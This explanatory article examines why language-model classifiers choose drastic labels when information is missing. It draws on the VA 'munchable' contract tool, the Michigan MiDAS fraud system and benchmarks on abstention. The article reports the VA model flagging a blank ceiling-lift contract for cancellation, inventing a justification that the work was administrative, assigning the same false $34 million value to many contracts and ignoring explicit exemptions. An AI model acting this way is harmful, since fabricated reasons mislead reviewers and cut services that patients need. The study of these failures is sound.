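# Why language-model classifiers may recommend the drastic option when information is missing

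## What happened when a language model reviewed a contract it had no information about?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that generates text in response to instructions, called a prompt. Organisations also use these models to sort items. A government department might use one to divide its contracts into those to cancel and those to keep, and a funder might do the same with its grants. A model used this way is called a language-model classifier. Its prompt gives a fixed list of permitted labels, called the label set, and the model assigns one to each item. Often one label is the drastic option, meaning that it leads to an action more severe or harder to reverse than the others. A classifier can return that label even when the text about an item is blank or cut short, as happened in a well-documented case during a US government review of contracts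 in 2025.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for more than nine million former members of the armed forces. In March 2025 a software engineer there, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a tool that used a language model to look for contracts the department could cancel, which he called "munchable". The investigative newsroom ProPublica later obtained the code and its prompts, and described one contract for which the model had entered "not found" in every field, including basic ones such as the contract number and total value. The model still labelled the contract munchable.

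The model also produced a reason, which began with the words "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". This was followed by an assumption that the contract was for administrative or related services, and then a statement that the contract met the criteria.

In fact the contract paid for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use these lifts to reposition patients. The contract describes them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" that need proper maintenance and inspection.

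A plain description of the work existed, but the model's answer reflected none of it. ProPublica presents this as a case where the model had no information about the contract, but doesn't trace where the description was lost. The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, and the passage about the lifts may have come later. Or the software may have failed to extract any readable text from the file, which would better explain why even the contract number was missing.

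### The right answer to a blank record

Flagging an item means giving it the label that marks it for action, which here was "munchable". If the model had seen the whole contract, the opposite label would have been better, because Lavingia had told it to spare anything that directly supported patient care. The ceiling-lift flag was therefore a false positive, meaning that the item should not have been flagged. A false negative is the reverse error, which here would mean leaving a wasteful contract unflagged.

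The model had a blank record of the contract, which supported neither label. *DOGE Days*, Lavingia's account of two months at the department, reproduces a post about VA paying roughly $380,000 a month for minor changes to a website. If the paperwork for that contract had come through empty, the same reasoning would have marked it munchable. Many people would have agreed, but the label would have been right by luck. Anyone who scored the tool only by whether its labels were correct would have counted this as a success and missed that the model had answered a question about a document it did not have.

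The model should have abstained, which means declining to choose a substantive label because the information does not support one. The simplest way to allow this is to add an insufficient-information label to the label set. A correct output for the blank record would then have been something like "insufficient information, no contract text received", and the next step would have been to find the contract.

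| Label | If VA needs the contract | If VA can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Munchable | False positive: needed work may stop | Correct flag |
| Not munchable | Correct | False negative: the spending continues |
| Insufficient information | Someone has to find the document | Someone has to find the document |

The tool ran in two passes, the first to extract details from a contract and the second to judge it. The first pass came close to handling missing information properly, because it marked each missing field "Not found", which was in effect an abstention. The second pass labelled contracts munchable or not munchable. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's reporting, quotes a line of the prompt that assigns "NOT munchable" to health-record systems and other computer infrastructure that directly supports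 patient care. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes the tiers behind those labels. Direct patient care was level 0, and consultants whose work VA could not bring in-house were level 1. The munchable tiers included diversity programmes and work "multiple layers removed" from the care of veterans. None of the tiers described is for a contract that the model cannot assess.

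If a classifier must always answer, it has a default, which is the label it gives an item when nothing in the record decides the matter. This is true whether or not its designer chose that default. For the ceiling-lift contract, the default was cancellation. A default of "keep" would have done less damage in this case, but a person reading the results could not have distinguished a contract that the model had examined and cleared from one whose text never arrived. Allowing the model to abstain would let the reader tell them apart.

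### How the tool came about

ProPublica reported that Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and entrepreneur, but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. On March 17, 2025, Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, then under Elon Musk, and went to work at the VA.

The first assignment was to review contracts. An executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia put the number of VA contracts at 90,000, while the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, gave 76,000. The existing method was to find each file, contact whoever was responsible and determine whether the department needed the service. Staff were not going to manage that for tens of thousands of contracts in a month, and Lavingia told ProPublica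 that the job was "not really possible" even with code.

By his own account, Lavingia proposed a simple script on the first day. It would extract the text from the contract files, have a language model flag candidates for cancellation, and list them in a spreadsheet for review. The first version, written with help from AI, was ready on the second day. Lavingia spent the rest of the week downloading contracts to a laptop and analysing them.

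Two constraints limited the model's review of contracts. Lavingia used older OpenAI models because VA already had an agreement that covered them, and both passes had a limit of 10,000 characters, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words. The second pass therefore judged each contract from its first few pages, which the reporters noted contain little more than sparse summary information. The experts they consulted were puzzled by the limit, since OpenAI's models supported inputs more than 50 times as long. The model routinely reviewed contracts with some of their information missing. This affected every long document, and the ceiling-lift record was an extreme case.

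The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including several for internet service at VA offices, which the model described in one justification as infrastructure several layers removed from clinical care. It also flagged a core piece of the department's own procurement system. These mistakes differ from the ceiling-lift one because the model had some information about what the internet contracts were for but misjudged how much the department depended on them, while it had no information about the ceiling-lift contract.

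The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica attributes errors of this kind to outdated versions of contracts and to irrelevant numbers that the model took from the page, and points out that accurate figures were available in public databases such as USASpending. Neither cause easily explains why the same figure appeared on about 1,100 contracts. It seems more likely that the model supplied a number where it had found none, which would make this error similar to the ceiling-lift error, but this is a guess.

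### The defences

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed the code's errors partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and said VA staff later corrected the contract values. His main defence was that the tool only produced a list with the munchable contracts at the top, that other people decided what to cancel, and that no contract ended without human review.

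The department defended the exercise more warmly. Kasperowicz said that as far as VA knew, nobody had done such a review before, and he called it a "commonsense precedent". He said VA would not cut contracts for services to veterans, and that without a contingency plan it would not cut work it could not do itself. In a later statement to ProPublica, he described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by VA employees, including the career specialists responsible for the contracts.

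Although the record was blank, the tool classed the contract as fit to cancel and gave a written reason that assumed the work was administrative. If the label had meant only that somebody should look at the contract, it would have been reasonable, perhaps even desirable, because a missing file is a good reason to look. But a reviewer who trusted the written reason would have started from a false belief about what the contract paid for, and a hurried reviewer might have checked no further.

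### What became of the flagged contracts

No public source gives the number of cancellations the tool caused. Several totals are circulating, and it is easy to credit the tool with more cancellations than the evidence supports.

In a press release of March 5, 2025, VA (2025) announced that it was cancelling 585 contracts after reviewing nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. Lavingia started work twelve days later, so his script could not have contributed to that announcement. VA officials later gave a total of nearly 600 cancellations, and by June, Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs had counted 655.

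The only figure linking the tool's list to actual cancellations comes from ProPublica, which identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had since cancelled. One paid to maintain a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments. Another covered blood sample analysis for a VA research project, and a third provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. Two dozen is a minimum, since VA would not release a full list. The figure also doesn't show how many cancellations the tool caused, because VA could have cancelled a flagged contract for other reasons. ProPublica does not name the ceiling-lift contract among the cancellations.

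The reporting prompted Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King to write to VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, in June 2025. In the letter, which the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs published, they asked for a review that might cover the use of AI to guide decisions and the recipient and purpose of each terminated contract that Lavingia had identified. According to ProPublica, they told the inspector general that the use of AI added "an entire new level of unease" about how the department was making and checking its decisions.

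The inspector general reported in September 2026 that VA had terminated 435 contracts, worth about $1.1 billion, for convenience, meaning that the government judged ending them to be in its own interest. Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, pointed out that this total was far below the $120.9 billion VA had first reported. The inspector general had examined 2,210 contract actions, and VA had reinstated the other 1,775 or had never terminated them for convenience, according to Mordowanec (2026) in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. Officials maintained that the terminations had done no harm.

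Much of the gap came from poor record-keeping. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a detailed Bureaucracy Times blog post on the inspector general's report, describes a list VA gave Congress of 1,667 contracts that it said it had terminated or was terminating. The true number was 366, and VA later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the others were orders that had ended normally, for goods such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. The values were inflated because a tracking dashboard miscalculated them and officials did not know contracting terms. These mistakes were separate from the language model's $34 million error, although both left the department with figures that were far off.

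The inspector general found that the reviews had generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, despite strict deadlines, according to Heckman (2026) in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. On February 21, 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, according to Bureaucracy Times. Lavingia arrived more than three weeks later, so the reviews were already rushed before the tool was written. The inspector general made no recommendations.

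Little has come out about the question the senators had raised about AI. The findings reported in the press concern deadlines, lists and dollar values, and don't include how many of the 435 terminated contracts the tool had flagged. The inspector general examined 2,210 actions, which are a different set from the 2,000-odd contracts on the tool's list. So 435 divided by 2,210, about 20 per cent, is not the share of the tool's flags that VA acted on.

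It is also unclear how long the tool stayed in use. Lavingia published a version of the code in late March 2025, with Musk's approval, and writes that he deployed a more finished version inside VA's cloud before he was dismissed on May 9. VA officials declined to tell ProPublica whether the department would keep using it.

### How much one record can prove

The ceiling-lift record shows that a language-model classifier, in real use, recommended cancelling a contract about which it had no information. The reporting doesn't show how often this happened, because it doesn't include how many records reached the model blank or how many of those the model flagged. If fifty did and the model flagged them all, the tool had a systematic fault, whereas flagging only one of the fifty would have been a fluke.

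The second possibility is hard to dismiss because of how the record came to light. ProPublica's source supplied the code and the contracts that the tool flagged, and according to GIJN the results came at least partly from the first attempts to run it. If the model had left other blank records alone, they would not have appeared among the flagged contracts. The models were also already out of date in early 2025, so the case is poor evidence of how a current model would treat the same record.

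The cause is uncertain too. The model's stated reason reads as if it were applying a rule that any contract showing no sign of patient care can be cancelled. That is suggestive, but a model's justification for a label may not describe how it chose the label. A better test would have been to resubmit the same empty record with a differently worded prompt, or with an "insufficient information" label available, and see whether the answer changed. ProPublica reports no such comparison, so we cannot separate the effect of Lavingia's instructions from any tendency in the model itself.

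## Did the instructions make cancellation the answer to missing information?

Several lines in the published parts of Lavingia's prompt make cancellation the more likely result when the model has no information about a contract, though none instructs it to cancel in that case. ProPublica published portions of the prompt with comments from experts in AI and government procurement, and Orlando Advocate reprints the wording. Readers can use these sources to work out what the model received when a record was empty.

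### The two requests

Both passes began with the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the request itself. In it, Lavingia told the model to always give a few sentences on who held the contract, what they supplied and who benefited. It also listed kinds of contract to cancel or keep, although the first pass only had to collect facts. The experts thought such irrelevant material could confuse the model. For a blank record, the word "always" seems the bigger problem, because it makes no exception for contracts the model has no information about.

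The first request was for ten items, including the contract number, the vendor, the value and a description of the work. The ceiling-lift contract has "Not found" entries because this request included an instruction to write those words for anything missing.

The second request asked for the judgement. Under the heading "contract information", the published code inserts the first 10,000 characters of the document again instead of the answers from the first pass, so it leaves out any "Not found" entries. If the file had yielded no text, the model received a long list of criteria and an empty space where the contract belonged, with no note that an earlier search had found nothing.

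Besides "munchable" and "not munchable", the model could answer "N/A", but only for a contract modification, which is an amendment to an existing contract. The ten items in the first pass included whether the document was a modification, so a blank record gave the model no grounds for this label either.

### Which contracts had to justify themselves

The prompt protects contracts at levels 0 and 1 and treats those at "Level 2+" as munchable. It describes Level 2+ as work multiple layers removed from veterans' care, so a strict reader would want some evidence of what the work was. But because the tiers are numbered, a looser reader could assume that any contract that doesn't qualify for level 0 or 1 must be level 2 or higher, which would make a blank contract munchable.

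Two other lines explicitly required a reason to keep a contract. One concerns IDIQ (indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity) contracts, under which an agency places orders as needs arise. For most services bought this way, the model was to consider termination "if not core medical/benefits". The other line made extensions for renovation or modernisation munchable "unless directly tied to patient care". The published parts contain no line telling the model to keep a contract unless something counted against it.

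The conditions for keeping a contract were also stricter than those for cancelling one. Consultants had to be "necessary", equipment "critical", and therapies "essential" with "proven efficacy". A service was munchable if VA's own employees could easily do the work. The model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason, yet a contract doesn't normally say whether the customer has staff who could take over. Cary Coglianese, who studies government use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that this judgement requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available workforce. Lavingia conceded that VA could not hire people for such work during a hiring freeze, and ProPublica reported that officials were aiming to cut around 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 staff. The model had none of this information, and even a complete contract would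 not have given it enough to judge whether VA employees could easily do the work.

The system prompt also instructed the model to "be more aggressive about termination" for IDIQ contracts outside core medical services and benefits processing. It listed three clarifications based on past errors, numbered from 2, and all of them added to what the model should cancel. Lavingia said that someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough", and that he had presumably disagreed with the first correction and dropped it.

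The prompt was less lopsided in other respects. Its main lists name 33 kinds of work to cancel and 25 to keep, and 17 of those to keep are audits, inspections and similar reviews under the heading "IMPORTANT EXCEPTIONS". Lavingia may have added that list after an early version flagged too many audits. If so, he had corrected errors in both directions, although only one set is labeled "past analysis errors". The model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts, so the exceptions didn't work well.

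### When a missing fact counts as a false one

Computer scientists studied this kind of reasoning in the 1970s, when they needed rules for answering questions from databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two assumptions. Under the open-world assumption, the answer to a question is unknown unless the stored facts prove it. Under the closed-world assumption, failure to prove a simple statement is enough to treat it as false. A traveller makes the closed-world assumption when they find no 3.15 to York in a railway timetable and conclude that there isn't one.

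Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a rule by which a program can reason like this: if every possible proof of a statement fails, infer that the statement is false. ProPublica summarises Lavingia's instruction as cancelling anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". Written for such a program, with *c* standing for a contract, it becomes:

*munchable(c)* if not *care(c)*

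The program tries to prove *care(c)*, but a blank record contains no facts that would prove it, so every attempt fails. The program then infers that the contract is not for patient care and is therefore munchable. It would reach the same conclusion even if the missing document showed that the contract was for patient care.

Clark also explained that the rule is safe when the database is "completed", meaning that the listed ways for a statement to be true are the only ways, because the rule yields only conclusions that would follow from such a database. A timetable comes close to this, because the railway means to list all its trains. The first 10,000 characters of a long contract are not close to complete, and a blank record is even less complete.

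The closed-world assumption also fails when one of two things must be true and the record proves neither. Suppose every contract pays for either patient care or support work. A program that applied the assumption to both possibilities would conclude from a blank record that the contract paid for neither, which contradicts the premise. Somebody has to decide which one the program should assume unless the record proves the other.

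*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1980) provided a way to write such decisions down. According to the University of Groningen's *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. If the prerequisite holds and nothing known contradicts the justifications, the program may draw the consequent. One rule for VA would be "if this is a contract, and nothing shows that it supports patient care, cancel it". Another would be "if this is a contract, and nothing shows that VA can do without it, keep it". Both are valid default rules, and the logic offers no reason to prefer either. The report version of the same paper (Reiter, 1979) described the conclusions of default rules as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn, but a cancelled contract is harder to reverse than a database entry.

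The two rules differ in where they put the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if nobody produces evidence. A criminal court puts it on the prosecution. If the prosecution fails, the accused goes free, even though the court has not established innocence. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied arguments from ignorance, held that it can be reasonable to reject a claim because nobody has found evidence for it. This depends largely on whether anyone has looked where the evidence would be. Someone who reads a whole contract and finds no mention of patients has a fair reason to think it isn't for patient care, but someone who has only a blank page does not.

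The table applies both burdens to three records.

| Contract record | Cancel unless shown to be patient care | Keep unless shown to be inessential |
|---|---|---|
| Shows patient care | Keep | Keep |
| Complete, but shows no patient care | Cancel | Keep, unless it also shows that VA can do without the work |
| Blank | Cancel | Keep |

The middle row shows a disagreement about policy. A contract for office internet service would be cancelled under the first rule and kept under the second. Coglianese read the prompt as assuming that contracts are "almost inherently wasteful", and thought some of the listed services were cheaper to contract out. A government could disagree and require a justification for every contract without making a logical error. The bottom row has little to do with that dispute, because its result depends on whether the software managed to read a file.

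### A system that treated silence as fraud

A rule of the first kind can do great damage without a language model. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, often with no human involvement. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on fixed sequences of if-then steps, called logic trees, that the agency had written.

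When MiDAS found a discrepancy, for example between the wages an employer reported and the benefits a person had claimed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system found by default that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

MiDAS went further than the closed-world assumption by treating the absence of an innocent explanation as a finding about what a person had intended. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine intent. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional.

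Silence is reasonable grounds for suspicion when someone has received a clear accusation and knows what will happen if they ignore it. Michigan's system often did not meet those conditions. The Associated Press (2017) reported a lawsuit alleging that the questions went to online accounts whose owners never saw them. According to the district court, the agency's new questionnaire gave no facts about the suspected fraud and dropped the old form's warning that failure to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

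Some people had replied, but the software could not read what they sent. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a man from Marquette whose faxed form went into a document store that MiDAS could not read. The system found that he had committed fraud, and an administrative judge reversed the finding in January 2015. As in the ceiling-lift case, the document existed but did not affect the decision.

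The Michigan agency also faced pressure to find fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised it to "reverse" a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. CSG also suggested offering fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But it recommended clearer wording on the form and having an examiner review the system's decisions. The agency did not adopt the clearer wording. According to the same court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, an agency official, advised against the fraud decision trees, but his advice "went unheeded".

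The agency's rule of finding fraud on the basis of unanswered questionnaires may predate the MiDAS software. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that the agency was already doing this, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022). FAST was defending itself, and the court did not rule on whether its claim was true.

People usually put the system's error rate at 93 per cent. That figure comes from a first, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the review, along with a total of 53,633 flagged cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

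The final review covered more cases and produced lower figures. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), divided 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed into two groups:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

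Together, these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent. The gap between the groups doesn't measure how much human review improved the decisions, because staff could apply the same logic trees as the software and the cases referred to them may already have been different.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS often identified real overpayments but wrongly labeled them fraud, with no evidence of intent. A finding of fraud carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380 after she did not answer a questionnaire. She said she had been unaware of it, though she admitted to deleting some of the agency's email notifications.

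Neither review separates fraud findings based on missing replies from those based on the answers people gave. The 93 and 85 per cent figures are error rates for the system's fraud findings as a whole, and the rate for findings based only on missing replies could be higher or lower.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In the federal case, an appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity, according to the opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The judges noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had 30 days to protest before a finding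 became final, and several levels of appeal after that. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

### What the model added

The cause is certain for MiDAS because a line in its logic tree classified a missing reply as fraud. The VA prompt has no equivalent line linking missing information to cancellation, so the model must have made part of that connection itself.

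The first half of the model's reason for cancelling the ceiling-lift contract was a lack of evidence of clinical work, which looks like Clark's rule. The model probably got that test from the prompt. ProPublica found some form of the phrase "direct patient care" in nearly every justification it reviewed, including those for contracts the model had plenty of information about.

The second half, in which the model assumed that the contract was for administrative or related services, has no source in the published instructions. It is also inconsistent with the first half, because the blank record contained no evidence of patient care or administrative work. A model that treated everything unstated as false would have ruled out both, but this one ruled out patient care and assumed administration.

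The prompt may still have encouraged the assumption. Most of its munchable categories described particular kinds of work, so the model needed to settle on a kind of work before it could place the contract in one of them. Many of the listed categories were administrative. The instruction to always describe the contract also encouraged the assumption. But the prompt mentioned wheelchairs, medicines and equipment maintenance too, and the model could have assumed one of those.

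The best evidence that the label set mattered comes from the tool's two passes. The model reported missing information in the pass that allowed it to, but chose cancellation in the pass that didn't. The comparison is not controlled, because finding a contract number is a different task from judging whether a contract is worth keeping. Allowing the model to write "Not found" also didn't always prevent wrong answers. The model could write it for dollar values too, but the tool still gave about 1,100 contracts the same wrong figure of $34 million.

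The model also broke explicit rules. The prompt exempted audits of medical billing and coding compliance. Yet in one case, the model's justification described the services as essential to accurate medical records and billing, then flagged the contract as a "soft service". The model chose the drastic option even though it had the information and an instruction that seems to cover the case.

With the full text, the model would have had good reason to keep the ceiling-lift contract. The prompt's list of direct patient care included "maintenance of critical medical equipment", and the contract described the lifts as critical. But the prompt also listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, and hospitals use that term for inspecting, maintaining and repairing medical devices. The prompt had no rule for which line took precedence. It also instructed the model to flag maintenance contracts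 that seemed overpriced, but included no prices for comparison.

An insufficient-information label would have removed the need to invent a purpose for the contract, but the way the model handled the audit exceptions suggests it might not always have used the label.

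## Can models tell missing evidence from evidence of absence?

To use an insufficient-information label well, a model must work out why a record leaves something out. A record may not mention patient care because the contract has nothing to do with patients, or because the pages describing the work never reached the model. The omission justifies answering "no" only when the text fully covers the subject of the question.

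*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented conference, MLConf 2024. Someone asks whether any paper in any track had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and gets a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, because the search may have missed a paper. The answer is also unknown if the list is the official index of the main track, which is complete for that track but omits the others.

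The titles are identical in all three cases. Only the evidence coverage changes, meaning how much of what the question asks about is in the text. A missing title justifies "no" only if the text is complete for whatever it covers and covers everything the question asks about. In Min and colleagues' notation, the second condition is S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence. The closed-world assumption can therefore be right for one question and wrong for another about the same record. The main-track index justifies "no" to a question about the main track but not to one about the whole conference.

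### A test that changes only the coverage

Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, to test whether models make this distinction. Its controlled part has 2,500 matched pairs about invented student records, grant rules, drug warnings, legal rules and catalogues. Both versions in a pair contain the same question and the same facts, which never include the thing the question asks about. One version presents the facts as a complete source for the question. In half of the pairs, the other version presents them as a partial source, like the keyword search. In the rest, it presents them as a complete source for the wrong scope, like the main-track index. The model must answer either "certified negative", meaning a justified "no", or "unknown".

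Over-closure means answering "no" when the text does not cover the question, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the text is complete and justifies "no". Each is measured as a share of the items where that error is possible. Paired sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the model answers both items correctly, so a model that gives the same answer to everything scores zero.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which have about 9 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Without special instructions, over-closure was 37.2 per cent for Qwen, 40.8 for Haiku and 76.0 for Gemma. Under-closure was 21.6 per cent for Qwen, 11.8 for Haiku and 0.9 for Gemma. All three models leaned towards "no", and Gemma did so heavily. Paired sensitivity was 42.8 per cent for Qwen, 47.6 for Haiku and 23.2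 for Gemma, whose score was slightly below the 25 per cent that tossing a coin for each answer would give.

Even the plainest prompt in this test included the question of whether "the observed absence licenses a negative answer", which alerts a model to the possibility that it doesn't. The published parts of the VA prompt contain nothing similar. Error rates could be higher in ordinary use, although Min and colleagues did not test a prompt that left the issue out.

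### "Master index" and "highlights digest"

Partial sources led to more errors than sources with the wrong scope. Without special instructions, Haiku answered "no" to both members in 67.9 per cent of pairs with a partial source, compared with 13.3 per cent of pairs with a wrong-scope source. For Gemma, the figures were 97.9 and 53.9 per cent.

How a source was described also mattered. Some items stated outright that a list was complete or partial, some paraphrased this, and others only implied it through the source's name. In one pair of the last kind, the complete version attributes a list of titles to the "master index" of the conference proceedings, while the partial version attributes the same titles to the "highlights digest". A highlights digest leaves things out, so the answer for the partial version is unknown.

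Models rarely recognised that a source was partial when this was only implied. Under the four main sets of instructions, they gave the right answer for at most 27.9 per cent of these sources, and Gemma usually got none right. They were right on at least 82.4 per cent of the sources implied to be complete, so in effect they treated most sources as complete. Asking Qwen to check its first answer raised its score on the partial sources to 57.7 per cent, but its score on the complete ones was then only 53.8 per cent.

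The correct answers here come from how the researchers built the items, not from a panel of human readers. An index that "lists these paper titles" might also list others, so "unknown" could be defensible for both members of a pair. This would excuse some under-closure, but not answering "no" based on a highlights digest.

To find out where the reasoning first went wrong, Min and colleagues had the models fill in a three-part form before giving a label. A model described what the question covered, then what the evidence covered and whether it was complete, and finally stated whether the evidence covered the whole question. In the forms that ended in a wrong answer, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (50.1 per cent of these forms for Qwen, 45.4 for Haiku and 72.0 for Gemma). The researchers acknowledge that what a model writes on the form may not reflect how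 it reached its answer. Still, the result fits the trouble with digests, since the models went wrong more often in judging the evidence than in drawing the conclusion.

### What instructions changed

Six sets of instructions gave these results, with over-closure first and under-closure second:

| Instructions | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
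| Rule about complete coverage | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" whenever in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, then a check of the first answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Three-part form | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |

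Stating the rule helped all three models overall, and step-by-step reasoning helped further. The other prompt changes largely reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt roughly halved its over-closure, from 26.9 to 13.0 per cent, but more than doubled its under-closure, from 13.2 to 30.6 per cent. The self-check made Qwen more cautious and Gemma less cautious.

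Models did best when they were given both a clear statement of the source's coverage and a rule for using it. On pairs that stated whether the source was complete or partial, paired sensitivity reached 94.9 to 100 per cent with the rule and step-by-step reasoning. Without the rule, scores on these pairs were 45.4 per cent for Qwen, 38.0 for Haiku and 3.8 for Gemma. More reasoning did little to help a model that had misread a digest as a full index. On pairs that only implied the coverage, scores stayed almost as low as before, at 15.1 per cent or lower, even with both the rule and reasoning.

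### Real documents

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of questions about real documents (computational linguistics conference proceedings and US drug labels). Each question asks whether an exact phrase appears and comes with three versions of the evidence. One is complete for the question, one is complete for a narrower scope, and one is only an extract.

On the proceedings, the models did worse with extracts than with narrower but complete indexes in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and instructions, and no better in the other two. The balance between the two errors was much less stable. Given the rule alone, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those where a complete index justified "no". Haiku, with the same rule, was right on 99.2 per cent of the complete indexes and only 3.0 per cent of the extracts. Results on the invented records would have been a badly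 misleading guide to how a given model and prompt would behave on real ones.

Results on the drug labels were more encouraging. The extracts came from the Highlights section, which carries a notice that it does not contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered "unknown" for at least 85 per cent of these extracts. Despite the notice, Haiku did so for only 18.7 per cent without the rule and 19.9 per cent with the rule but no reasoning.

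### Some models err towards "unknown"

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the model a rule for treating missing facts, so the model does not have to judge what the record covers. In one scenario, software that has passed its tests may go live if it also has approval, but the record does not mention approval. The claim that it may go live is then unknown under an open-world rule and false under a closed-world rule. Under a third rule, the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and only those count as false when missing. The benchmark presents each of its 320 scenarios, some of them about procurement, under all three rules.

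Here the larger models' main error was answering "unknown" too often. DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 made no mistakes when the third rule left a missing fact open. When the prompt declared the record complete, they correctly answered "false" in only 50 to 62 per cent of cases. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced truth values with actions (approve, deny or ask for more information). These three models asked for more information in over 20 per cent of the cases they should have denied.

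Models have no general tendency to read silence as "no". Qwen, Haiku and Gemma did so when they had to infer coverage from context, while DeepSeek and Mistral did the opposite when they had an explicit rule. The studies used different models and different kinds of question, so we can't attribute the reversal to the explicit rule alone. The task is feasible, since Llama 4 Maverick gave the right answer under all three rules in 99.3 per cent of the scenarios where the rule changed the answer.

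### Partly relevant text

A record with some relevant information can be more misleading than an obviously blank one, as Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found in *CLADE* with questions about drugs. One question was which disease lovastatin treats, and the answer is familial hyperlipidemia. A page that mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases, is accurate and relevant but does not show which disease in that family is the answer. Every question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

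The researchers compared pages that named only the disease's family with pages about the drug that mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page that mentioned neither raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points over asking the question with no page. A page with only the family name raised it by 14.7 points, 13.8 fewer. The models therefore answered more often with the family name present, and many of the additional answers were wrong. The effect was large for two of the models and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

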